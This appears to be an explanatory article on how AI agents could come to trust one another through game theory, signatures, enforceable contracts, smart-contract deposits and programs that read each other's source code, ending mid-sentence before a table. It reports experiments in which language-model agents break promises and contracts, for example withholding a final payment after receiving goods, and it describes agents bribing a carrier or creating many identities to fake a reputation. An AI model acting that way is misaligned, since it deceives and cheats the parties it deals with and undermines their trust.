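# How AI agents could establish trust: formal contracts, provenance records, limited monitors and revealed source code

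## Why willing agents may still fail to cooperate

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions on behalf of itself or of a person or organisation, called its principal. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in an update on technical safeguards that such agents can already make purchases, send emails and execute code. Some of the parties they deal with will be other agents with other principals. The problem of trust between agents is how one can have good grounds for relying on another. Work on it draws on game theory, cryptography and computer security. Researchers have proposed contracts that a mechanism enforces, records of where an agent came from and what it has done, monitors with provable limits on their power and output, and commitments that an agent makes by showing its source code. Game theorists were already running experiments on the underlying difficulty in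 1950.

### The deal as a game

Take two purchasing agents that work for two manufacturers. One firm has spare connectors, the other has spare sensors, and each needs what the other has. The agents agree to swap. Each must now either ship the goods it promised (cooperate) or keep them and wait for the other's parcel (defect), and each must choose before it can see what the other has done. They will not deal with each other again. Suppose the outcomes are worth this much, with the first agent's payoff written first:

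| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) also describes it as a trade between two people who each want the other's cap, and adds that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome or avoid the dilemma.

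If the second agent ships, the first gets 3 by shipping and 5 by keeping its goods. If the second does not ship, the first gets 0 by shipping and 1 by keeping its goods. Keeping the goods is better either way, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The second agent faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so each agent ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both shipped. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by keeping its goods.

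The argument only requires each agent to know its own payoffs, so better prediction does not help. An agent that was certain its counterpart would ship would know it could get 5 by not shipping.

Many principals would not want their agents to cheat. Suppose both agents value an honest swap at 5 and a successful cheat at only 3, with the other numbers unchanged. The game is now a Stag Hunt. If neither agent randomizes, it has two equilibria, one where both ship and one where neither does. An agent that ships alone still gets 0. If it thinks its counterpart will ship with probability *p*, shipping is worth 5*p* and keeping the goods is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should ship only when *p* is above one third. Two willing agents can therefore both hold back. Neither can see the other's payoffs, so neither can be sure which of the two games it is in.

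### What a promise is worth

The obvious remedy is for the agents to tell each other that they will ship. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send, bind nobody, and can't be verified by outsiders. Cheap talk can still be useful, and a listener can judge it by asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. Easy work would bore her if her ability is high, and hard work would overwhelm her if it is low, so she wants the job that suits her. She has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe what she says about her ability. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim.

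The swap fails that test. An agent that plans to ship wants its counterpart to ship too, because its own payoff then rises from 0 to 3. An agent that plans to cheat wants this even more, because its payoff rises from 1 to 5. Both will send the same message, and the message doesn't change the payoffs, so defection still dominates. A promise works somewhat better in the Stag Hunt, where an agent that expects to be believed does best by keeping its word.

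Experiments with large language models (LLMs), the systems on which most current agents run, fit this picture only roughly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models four one-shot dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. All the recent models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. However, the instruction to maximise points rules out the honest principal described in the previous paragraphs.

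*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added public promises. The experimenters told each of nine models what it and the other players had announced in a one-shot game, then asked for its actual move. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, but this figure includes games in which changing plans helped the model and hurt nobody. When breaking the promise would help the model but hurt the group, as in the swap, the models broke it 38.4% of the time. The experimenters wrote the announcements, and a model might treat a promise it wrote itself differently.

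Some evidence suggests that talk does help agents cooperate. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. When the models could exchange a one-sentence message before each move, they switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time, down from 63.8%, and cooperated 18 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the game. However, these were repeated games, and without messages two of the models switched actions almost every round, even in a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. The messages may mostly have made play more consistent among models that were not following the payoffs to begin with.

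*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a single broadcast word raised cooperation among LLM agents from 0% to 96.7% in a four-player Stag Hunt, a game where theory predicts that communication is more likely to help. The paper then adds agents that signal cooperation but defect. Some models stopped cooperating once they detected the betrayal, while others kept trying to cooperate, which raised the defectors' payoffs.

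### Commitments, and the trouble with reputation and law

The agents lack a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others have good reason to expect will be kept even when the promiser would gain by breaking it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from traffic. A driver wants to cross several busy lanes, and another driver will make room only if it is certain that the first will move on and not stay in the gap.

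In the swap, the commitment also has to be conditional. If an agent binds itself to ship no matter what, its counterpart can get 5 by not shipping. If the agent can credibly bind itself to ship exactly when the counterpart ships, the counterpart gets 3 by shipping and 1 by not shipping, so it no longer gains by defecting. Because both agents move at once, neither can wait to see what the other does, so they need another way to make shipping conditional. The agents' programs might read each other before either moves, or a contract might penalize defection.

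*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, gives reasons to doubt that machines will establish trust more easily than people do. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as brains are, and humans at least share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social coordination.

People mostly get each other to cooperate through repeated dealing, reputation and law. Repetition works because someone who cheats today can lose business tomorrow. Suppose that after each swap there is a probability *d* that the same two agents meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation has an expected value of 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating at once is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected value of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The two are equal, at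 6, when *d* is one half, and cooperation is worth more when *d* is higher. For agents that meet only once, *d* is zero, so cooperating is again worth 3 and cheating 5.

Reputation is supposed to help strangers cooperate by showing them how an agent treated others. Tewolde and colleagues also tested this, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. Without any mechanism, their models averaged 0.07. The average rose to 0.59 when models played repeatedly with the same partner, but only to 0.32 when they changed partners and could see each one's recent history. Adding the histories of the partners' own partners lowered it to 0.23. Cooperation stayed this low even though the records were accurate and no model could get rid of its own.

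Real agents may be able to cheat and then start again. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good record attracts business. The record gives the agent future income to protect, but it also increases the value passing through the agent's hands at any moment, which the agent could steal. An agent that cheats loses its standing, pays some cost to resume business and restarts from a worse position. Reputation keeps it honest only if those losses, together with any penalty, exceed the immediate gain from cheating. The losses are smaller when new identities are cheap and agents can rebuild quickly.

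A cheat with many identities can also build a false reputation before it needs one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which one agent registers many identities, has them endorse it, and drowns out real customers' warnings. This is a Sybil attack, and copying makes it easy to carry out. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that apparently separate agents are distinct.

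Legal enforcement also depends on knowing who is behind an agent, because a plaintiff needs someone to sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that counterparties could be more willing to deal with an agent tied to a legal entity, because recourse would be easier if something went wrong. That tie is harder to establish in a hypothetical scenario from *How to Count AIs* (2026), in which one model spawns 17 instances, consults a second company's model and delegates to open systems of unknown origin. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in late 2025 that identity schemes for agents were still at an early stage.

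### What a counterpart needs to know

An agent facing a stranger therefore has several separate things to find out before it ships anything. Each corresponds to a different tool.

| The counterpart's question | Tool | What the tool supplies |
|---|---|---|
| What will this agent do? | Revealed source code | The agent's program, for the counterpart to read before it moves |
| Is that really the program running? | Attestation | A signed statement, usually from hardware, of which program a machine has loaded |
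| Where did it come from? | Provenance record | Tamper-evident evidence of how people made, changed and used the agent |
| Will it stay as it is? | Limited monitor | A checking program whose task, resources, powers and outputs have bounds that the monitored parties can verify |
| What happens if it breaks the deal? | Formal contract | An agreement precise enough for a machine to check or enforce |

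These solutions depend on one another. An agent can show an honest program and run a different one, so revealed code without attestation is little better than a promise. A contract that imposes fines won't deter an agent that has an empty account and can discard its identity.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most of these tools rely on two pieces of cryptography. One is the hash, a string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the 64-character hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of an agent's program, anyone who later receives a copy can check that its hash matches the published one.

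Digital signatures give evidence of who produced a file, which a hash alone can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. To sign a message, the signer's software combines the message's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key.

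Suppose the first purchasing agent signs and sends the message "I will ship 100 connectors by Friday." The second agent verifies the signature with the first agent's public key. If somebody alters 100 to 10 on the way, the hash changes and the check fails. If the first agent later denies the promise, the second can show the signed message to a court or to a program that enforces contracts. The signature makes the promise verifiable but doesn't make the first agent ship, so it matters only if something then acts on the evidence.

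### The trusted base and the specification gap

To rely on even this small guarantee, the second agent must trust the hash formula, the signing software, the first agent to have kept its private key secret, and whatever source told it that the public key belongs to the first agent. A thief who has copied the private key can forge a promise that passes every check. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work as claimed for the guarantee to hold. It is seldom empty, and it often includes a company or a piece of hardware that people leave out when they cite the guarantee.

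The other weak point is the wording. If the first agent ships 100 broken connectors on Thursday, it has done what the signed message required, but the second agent's principal has still lost its sensors. This difference between the literal meaning of a formal statement and what the parties meant by it is called the specification gap. Better cryptography does not narrow the gap, because the cryptography already worked correctly.

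Fixing one weakness can worsen the other. The agents could rewrite the promise to require 100 *working* connectors, which is closer to what they meant. But then someone has to test the connectors and report the result, which adds the tester to the trusted base.

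## Contracts that change what defection pays

The simplest formal contract requires one party to pay another if a machine observes certain actions. The parties can still do whatever they like, but the payment changes which action is worth most to them.

Suppose the two purchasing agents sign a contract under which an agent that doesn't ship pays the other an amount *t*. If neither ships, the two payments cancel. The payoffs of the swap become:

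| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | *t*, 5 − *t* |
| **First agent defects** | 5 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If the second agent ships, the first gets 3 by shipping and 5 − *t* by keeping its goods, so shipping is better when *t* is above 2. If the second agent keeps its goods, the first gets *t* by shipping and 1 by keeping its goods, so shipping is better when *t* is above 1. Any *t* above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant. At *t* = 2.5, for example, an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by shipping.

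If the penalty is too small, only one agent may ship. At *t* = 1.5, an agent still gets more by cheating a cooperator than by shipping (3.5 against 3), but it now also gets more by shipping to a cheat than by holding back (1.5 against 1). If neither agent randomizes, the only equilibria are the two in which one agent ships and the other doesn't.

Both agents have reason to sign a contract with *t* above 2, because each expects 3 with it and 1 without it. The contract also helps when they don't know each other's payoffs. An honest agent that values the swap at 5 and a successful cheat at 3 will ship whenever *t* is above 1. Since each agent's best choice depends only on its own payoffs and on *t*, a penalty above 2 is enough whichever kind of agent the other one is.

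### Learning agents that sign contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, applied this approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs each learn by trial and error to increase their own reward. In their method, one agent proposes a contract from a fixed set before the game, and the others accept or reject it. If all accept, the environment adds the contract's transfers to the agents' rewards throughout the game. Otherwise, they play the original game. The transfers always sum to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating any. A contract can also include a one-off transfer at signing.

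They proved that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the new game gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve together. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent's threat to refuse work it would benefit from doing. The proof uses a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan. The fine equals the most an agent could earn in the entire game.

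The result depends on strong assumptions. All agents must observe the full state of the game, and the contract must be able to depend on that state and on everybody's actions. A simpler contract, based only on the state before and after each move, works only if any departure from the plan leaves a trace that identifies who departed. The fines must be very large, for example 100 if an agent can earn at most 1 per step and values each step at 99% of the one before. Only one agent may propose contracts, because with several proposers an agent can gain by steering the game towards a position from which it will bargain better later. Finally, the result assumes perfect enforcement, in which the environment changes the rewards directly and no agent can break a contract it has signed.

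Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five environments with two, four and eight agents.

| Environment | The dilemma | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the others do | Defectors pay the other agents |
| Public Goods | Investment earns 20% for the group but loses money for the investor | Agents pay for whatever they do not invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few are left | An agent that eats an apple in a sparse patch pays the others |
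| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing | The other agents pay the cleaner for each piece of waste |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance |

The experiments compared contracts with three alternatives: training agents separately, letting agents give each other rewards at any time, and training a single controller to run all the agents for their total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts reached the best possible total reward for every group size, while separate training and gifts both ended in a poor equilibrium. Gifts fail here because the giver can't commit to one before the other agent moves.

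Contracts were harder to learn in the more complex environments. An agent can't tell how useful a contract is until it knows how everyone will play under it. Contracts did badly in Cleanup with four or eight agents when the agents used a standard learning algorithm. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first and taught them to propose and accept contracts afterwards. Contracts then matched or beat the single controller in Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge in almost every case. Separate training did best in two-agent Harvest, where the field was so large that the agents seldom interfered with each other. The single controller beat the new training method in Public Goods.

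The researchers identified the harmful or helpful act in each environment and wrote a contract clause about it. The agents only had to settle on one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. Finding the right clause may be harder than agreeing on the number.

### Contracts that language models write for themselves

Language models can propose their own contract terms. Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediation were more effective at getting models to cooperate than repeated play and reputation. In mediation, players can let a third party move for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so. However, the games were short and had only a few possible actions for a contract to cover.

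*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a longer game. Two players cross a four-by-four board and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can break these promises. The researchers told six models to play selfishly and had each play a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of their promises on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

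The models could then negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

| Contract | How it works | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both players finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Promises only | 0.77 | 60% |
| Squares, in code | A program transfers a chip when a player enters a listed square | 0.89 | 79% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | A judge model rereads the negotiation before each move and decides whether the deal covers it | 0.75 | 57% |
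| Points, in code | A program transfers up to 20 points when a player finishes | 0.78 | 62% |

The contracts in ordinary language did worst on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players finished 46% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the code version. Errors by the judge probably don't explain this, since the researchers found only three in the 1,155 moves it approved, although that count leaves out any moves it wrongly refused. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, while the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange the rest during the game. Players with a contract in ordinary language seem to have treated it as complete. They proposed less than half as many further deals as players with the code version, and when they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time,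 compared with 74% for the code version.

Enforcement made the most difference when a reliable model met an unreliable one. Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of its 102 promises in games where it moved first against GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points in those games, compared with 48.5 under the code contract for squares. But all six models are older or smaller than the leading models of 2026, and most played each board only once per contract type.

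More capable models don't keep unenforced contracts reliably either. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in an 11-week catering deal. Each model was told to maximise its own gain under a contract with a partner that complied until the model broke the terms. The models breached first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food. The models breached about as often when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but they also earned less.

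### Deposits and smart contracts

In the experiments with enforcement, the researchers' own software moved the rewards. Agents from different companies need someone or something else to hold the money. One candidate is a smart contract, a program that can hold funds and release them only according to its own rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends smart contracts for agents on the grounds that nobody can take an agent to court. In its example, one agent hires another and deposits the fee, the hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and pays.

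A smart contract for the swap could work like this:

1. The two agents agree on the program and place it on the blockchain, where both can read it.
2. Each agent deposits 2.5. The deal begins only when both deposits have arrived.
3. Each agent ships its goods or keeps them. A carrier signs a receipt for every parcel it delivers and sends the receipt to the program.
4. At the deadline, the program checks the receipts. If both agents shipped, or neither did, it returns both deposits. If only one shipped, that agent receives both.

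The deposit serves as *t*. It also deals with an agent that has an empty account and a disposable identity, because that agent must hand over the money before it can cheat. But deposits tie up funds. An agent with ten swaps under way has to lock up 25.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for handling damage that agents do to other people's databases, code or cloud services. Before the agent acts, its operator registers what the agent may touch, how to undo a mistake, which losses are covered and how to calculate compensation. The operator also deposits enough to cover the largest possible payout. If the agent deletes too many records, for example, the system first tries to restore them from a backup. Signed receipts record the deletion and whatever the backup could not recover,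 and the customer claims compensation for the remaining loss.

The customer must stake money on the claim, and anyone can dispute it during a challenge period by staking money too. If nobody does, the program pays. Claims with weak evidence, such as a receipt signed only by the operator's own software, go to human-style arbitration instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises parties to name arbitrators and agree on standards of evidence in advance, but warns that arbitration resolves disputes only at human speed.

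The challenge period protects the deposit only if somebody finds it worthwhile to check claims. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each stake *b*, the winner takes the loser's stake, and checking a claim costs *c*. A challenger that believes a claim is false with probability *p* expects to gain *pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* − *c*. This is positive only when *p* is above (1 + *c*/*b*)/2. If checking is nearly free, the challenger needs to be just over 50% sure. If checking costs 60% of the stake, it needs to be over 80% sure. If checking costs as much as the stake, no challenge is worth making, so false claims are easiest to get away with when stakes are small.

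In a simulated database test, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their blockchain-based system reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service, in which one company holds the deposits, did exactly as well, so the blockchain did not improve compensation for covered losses. Its advantage is that no company can refuse to pay out or suppress a dispute, which matters only if the parties can't agree on a company they both trust.

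### False inputs, bribes and many identities

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) uses the record of blockchain markets to look for weaknesses in this kind of commitment. A smart contract follows its rules reliably, but it has no direct information about the world, and in the swap it relies entirely on the carrier's receipts. Even if the program works as designed, an agent that bribes the carrier can collect 2.5 from a counterpart that shipped.

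Sun and colleagues illustrate the temptation to bribe using a game in which a mediator sends two drivers random signals about who should go first. A driver that obeys the signals averages about 4.3 points. One that pays the mediator to favour it gets 7, so it can afford a generous bribe. Because the signals are supposed to be random, a single favourable signal doesn't prove bribery. The agents could take turns as mediator, but an operator that runs many identities could take more than its share of the turns. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks an impractical remedy for such Sybil attacks.

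Destroying the penalty instead of paying it to the victim removes one motive for lying, because a false accusation no longer earns the accuser anything. Sun and colleagues mention commitments to destroy value, and the swap can use one too. Suppose the program destroys a defector's deposit of 2.5. Cheating a cooperator is still worth 2.5, against 3 for shipping. Defecting against a defector is now worth −1.5, against 0 for shipping, so cooperation still dominates. However, an agent that really is cheated gets no compensation.

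The operators of the computers that run the blockchain can also exploit agents. One operator decides the order in which each batch of transactions takes effect, and can often see those transactions beforehand. An operator who sees that an agent is about to buy sensors can buy them first and resell them at a higher price. Because of this practice, called front-running, an agent's public commitment can give others information to use against it.

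### Who gains from the terms

A contract can make cooperation worthwhile for everybody and still give nearly all the benefit to one side. In the proof by Christoffersen and colleagues, the proposer sets the signing payment so that the others are no better off than without a contract. In the swap, cooperation raises the total from 2 to 6. The proposer could demand a signing payment of 1.9, which leaves it with 4.9 and its counterpart with 1.1. The counterpart still does better by accepting, because it would get only 1 without the contract.

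Language models bargain less ruthlessly than this, but Wyse and colleagues found that the first proposer still had an advantage in the board game. It secured about 60% of the points in points contracts, even on boards where neither player was in a stronger position. Contracts for squares came out nearly even. On boards where only one player needed help, these contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's positions and chips, the stronger player negotiated a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't, so an agent that reveals how badly it needs a deal may get worse terms.

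Models can also agree to terms that hurt them. In the catering negotiations, Sajja and colleagues found that 15.1% of the agreements did not benefit both sides. The models also left out clauses for spoiled ingredients or lost deliveries unless the prompt suggested them.

If the first agent to commit gets most of the surplus, agents will compete to be first. Sun and colleagues expect some to attack the communication network to block their rivals' commitments. A designer could limit transfers to make the division fairer. A cap on signing payments would leave the swap intact, but a cap of 2 on all transfers would remove the penalty that makes agents ship.

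People outside the contract have no say in its terms, and the theorem is about maximising the total reward of only the agents in the game. Two sellers' agents could use the same kind of contract to fine whichever one cuts its prices first. The agents would be cooperating successfully, but their customers would pay higher prices.

### Harm the contract cannot see or cover

A transfer can depend only on what can be observed under the contract. The carrier's receipt is the same whether or not the connectors work, so an agent can avoid a fine for not shipping by sending broken ones. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every departure from the plan is observable. If only some breaches are detected, a larger penalty is needed to deter them.

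Even when a breach is visible, its cause may not be clear. In the catering games, only the supplier knew how much food had spoiled. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'. An automatic fine for late food would therefore often have punished mistakes or bad luck. Honest suppliers would have to charge more to cover that risk, or refuse to sign.

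Some visible harms have no sensible price. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations from their system because nobody can reliably undo these harms or measure them in advance, and they leave actions that risk them to human approval. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes blocking forbidden actions before they happen, though the parties must still write the right terms.

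Finally, the gain from cheating can outgrow the deposit. A deposit of 2.5 is enough when cheating is worth 5. If a shortage raises the value of the kept goods to 50, an agent that cheats a cooperator ends up with 47.5, and only a deposit above 47 would have deterred it. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which somebody exploited such a mismatch between gains and penalties and caused a $20 million loss. Agents could set every deposit for the worst case, as the theorem does with its fines, but each would then have to lock up more than it expects to earn from most deals.

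## Cooperation between programs that read each other's source code

Contracts get agents to ship by changing the payoff from defection, but they require someone to hold the deposits. Two agents that can read each other's programs before they move may not need a contract. Suitable programs can cooperate in the one-shot swap with its original payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

### The program game

A program game is built on any ordinary game, such as the swap, which is called the base game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's text and then outputs a move in the base game, possibly at random. If the players submit programs P and Q, then P(Q) is the move that P outputs after reading Q, and the first player's payoff is *u*₁(P(Q), Q(P)), where *u*₁ gives its payoffs in the base game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would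 gain by changing only its own program. Theorists usually allow only programs that are certain to stop, or count a program that never stops as defecting.

According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) were the first to show that reading source code makes cooperation possible in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) later used the same idea to study program games in general, and Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium.

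The usual argument for defection fails in the program game because it assumes that neither agent's choice can affect the other's. If a player submits a different program, the opponent's program reads different source code and may make a different move.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The program from these early papers, often called CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs its own source code. The rules of the game can supply it, or the programmer can use a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

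If both agents submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both ship and each gets 3. If the first agent's principal switches to any other program, the second agent's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. The first agent then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it ships. Both payoffs are lower than 3, so the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, a folk theorem, so called because it resembles the folk theorems about repeated games. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a list of payoffs, one for each player, is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

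- **It is feasible.** The players could get these payoffs on average if each chose a move independently, perhaps at random.
- **It is individually rational.** Each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

The theorem restricts the available programs to avoid the problem of ones that never stop. In the swap, each agent's minimax payoff is 1, because an agent gets at most 1 when the other keeps its goods. Payoffs of 3 each therefore qualify, but so do payoffs of 1 each. Readable code allows cooperation but does not guarantee it, because no program can do better than defect against one that always defects.

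The theorem also covers lopsided deals. Both principals could submit a program under which, if the texts match, the first agent always ships and the second ships with probability 0.4. The first then gets an average payoff of 1.2 and the second gets 4.2. Neither principal gains by switching programs, because the other's agent would then defect. The theorem doesn't show which of these deals to expect. If the principals submit programs for different deals, the texts don't match and both agents defect.

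Even principals that want the same deal can fail to get it. Suppose both firms submit CliqueBot, but an engineer at the second firm adds a space at the end of a line. The space has no effect on what the program does, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each agent gets 1 instead of 3. The same happens if the two firms write the program in different languages. A CliqueBot could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to choose them in advance.

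### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither reaches a decision.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must be formal, meaning that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. The paper uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number.

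FairBot ships to an agent that always ships, but not to one that always defects. It is unexploitable: it never ships to an opponent that defects against it. This holds as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, because FairBot ships only after proving that its opponent will ship too.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, a discovery that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This outcome is harder to predict because each program seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted defection.

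The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. □*p* stands for the statement "there is a proof of *p*". The theorem is that if a formal system can prove □*p* → *p* ("if there is a proof of *p*, then *p* is true"), it can prove *p* itself.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove □*p* → *p* only for statements *p* that it can already prove. It therefore cannot prove the seemingly harmless principle that whatever it can prove is true. For example, if a system could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, so it would not be sound.

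For two FairBots, let *p* mean "the first agent ships" and *q* mean "the second agent ships". The argument then goes as follows:

1. By the definition of FairBot, *p* ↔ □*q* and *q* ↔ □*p*. Each agent ships exactly when there is a proof that the other does.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "*p* and *q*". Anyone can turn it into a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*, so □*p* and □*q* are both true.
3. By line 1, □*q* gives *p* and □*p* gives *q*. Both agents ship.
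4. Lines 2 and 3 show that □(*p* and *q*) → (*p* and *q*). The formal system can prove this too, because the argument uses only the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "*p* and *q*".
6. Each FairBot therefore has a proof that the other will ship, and both ship.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the argument avoids the endless waiting. For any statement *p*, logicians can construct a second statement, ψ, that is equivalent to □ψ → *p*. In words, ψ means "if this statement has a proof, then *p*". Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → *p* has a proof, because it is equivalent to ψ, and □ψ has a proof, because the system can check the proof of ψ. Together they yield a proof of *p*, and the theorem assumes that if *p* has a proof, *p* is true. So if ψ has a proof, *p* is true. This is what ψ means, so the argument so far proves ψ, and *p* follows.

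Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with programs that differ from it in spacing or programming language. Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

A FairBot cannot gain by switching to defection at the last moment, after it has proved that its counterpart will cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers two FairBots on computers in separate rooms that print their moves at the same time. Neither printed move can cause the other, but each program has read the other's source code. A program written to switch at the last moment and gain 2 would not be FairBot, and its counterpart would have read the different code, found no proof of cooperation, and defected.

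### PrudentBot

FairBot gets only 3 from CooperateBot, a program that ships to everybody, although it could safely take 5. Some principals may be content with 3, but Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, because many things that fit the description of a CooperateBot are owed nothing. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and nobody would repay it by infecting their friends.

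PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot keeps its goods and gets 5. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests.

The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that any statement lacks a proof in Peano Arithmetic. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so such a result would also prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

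With the payoffs of the swap, each program on the left earns the following against the program at the top:

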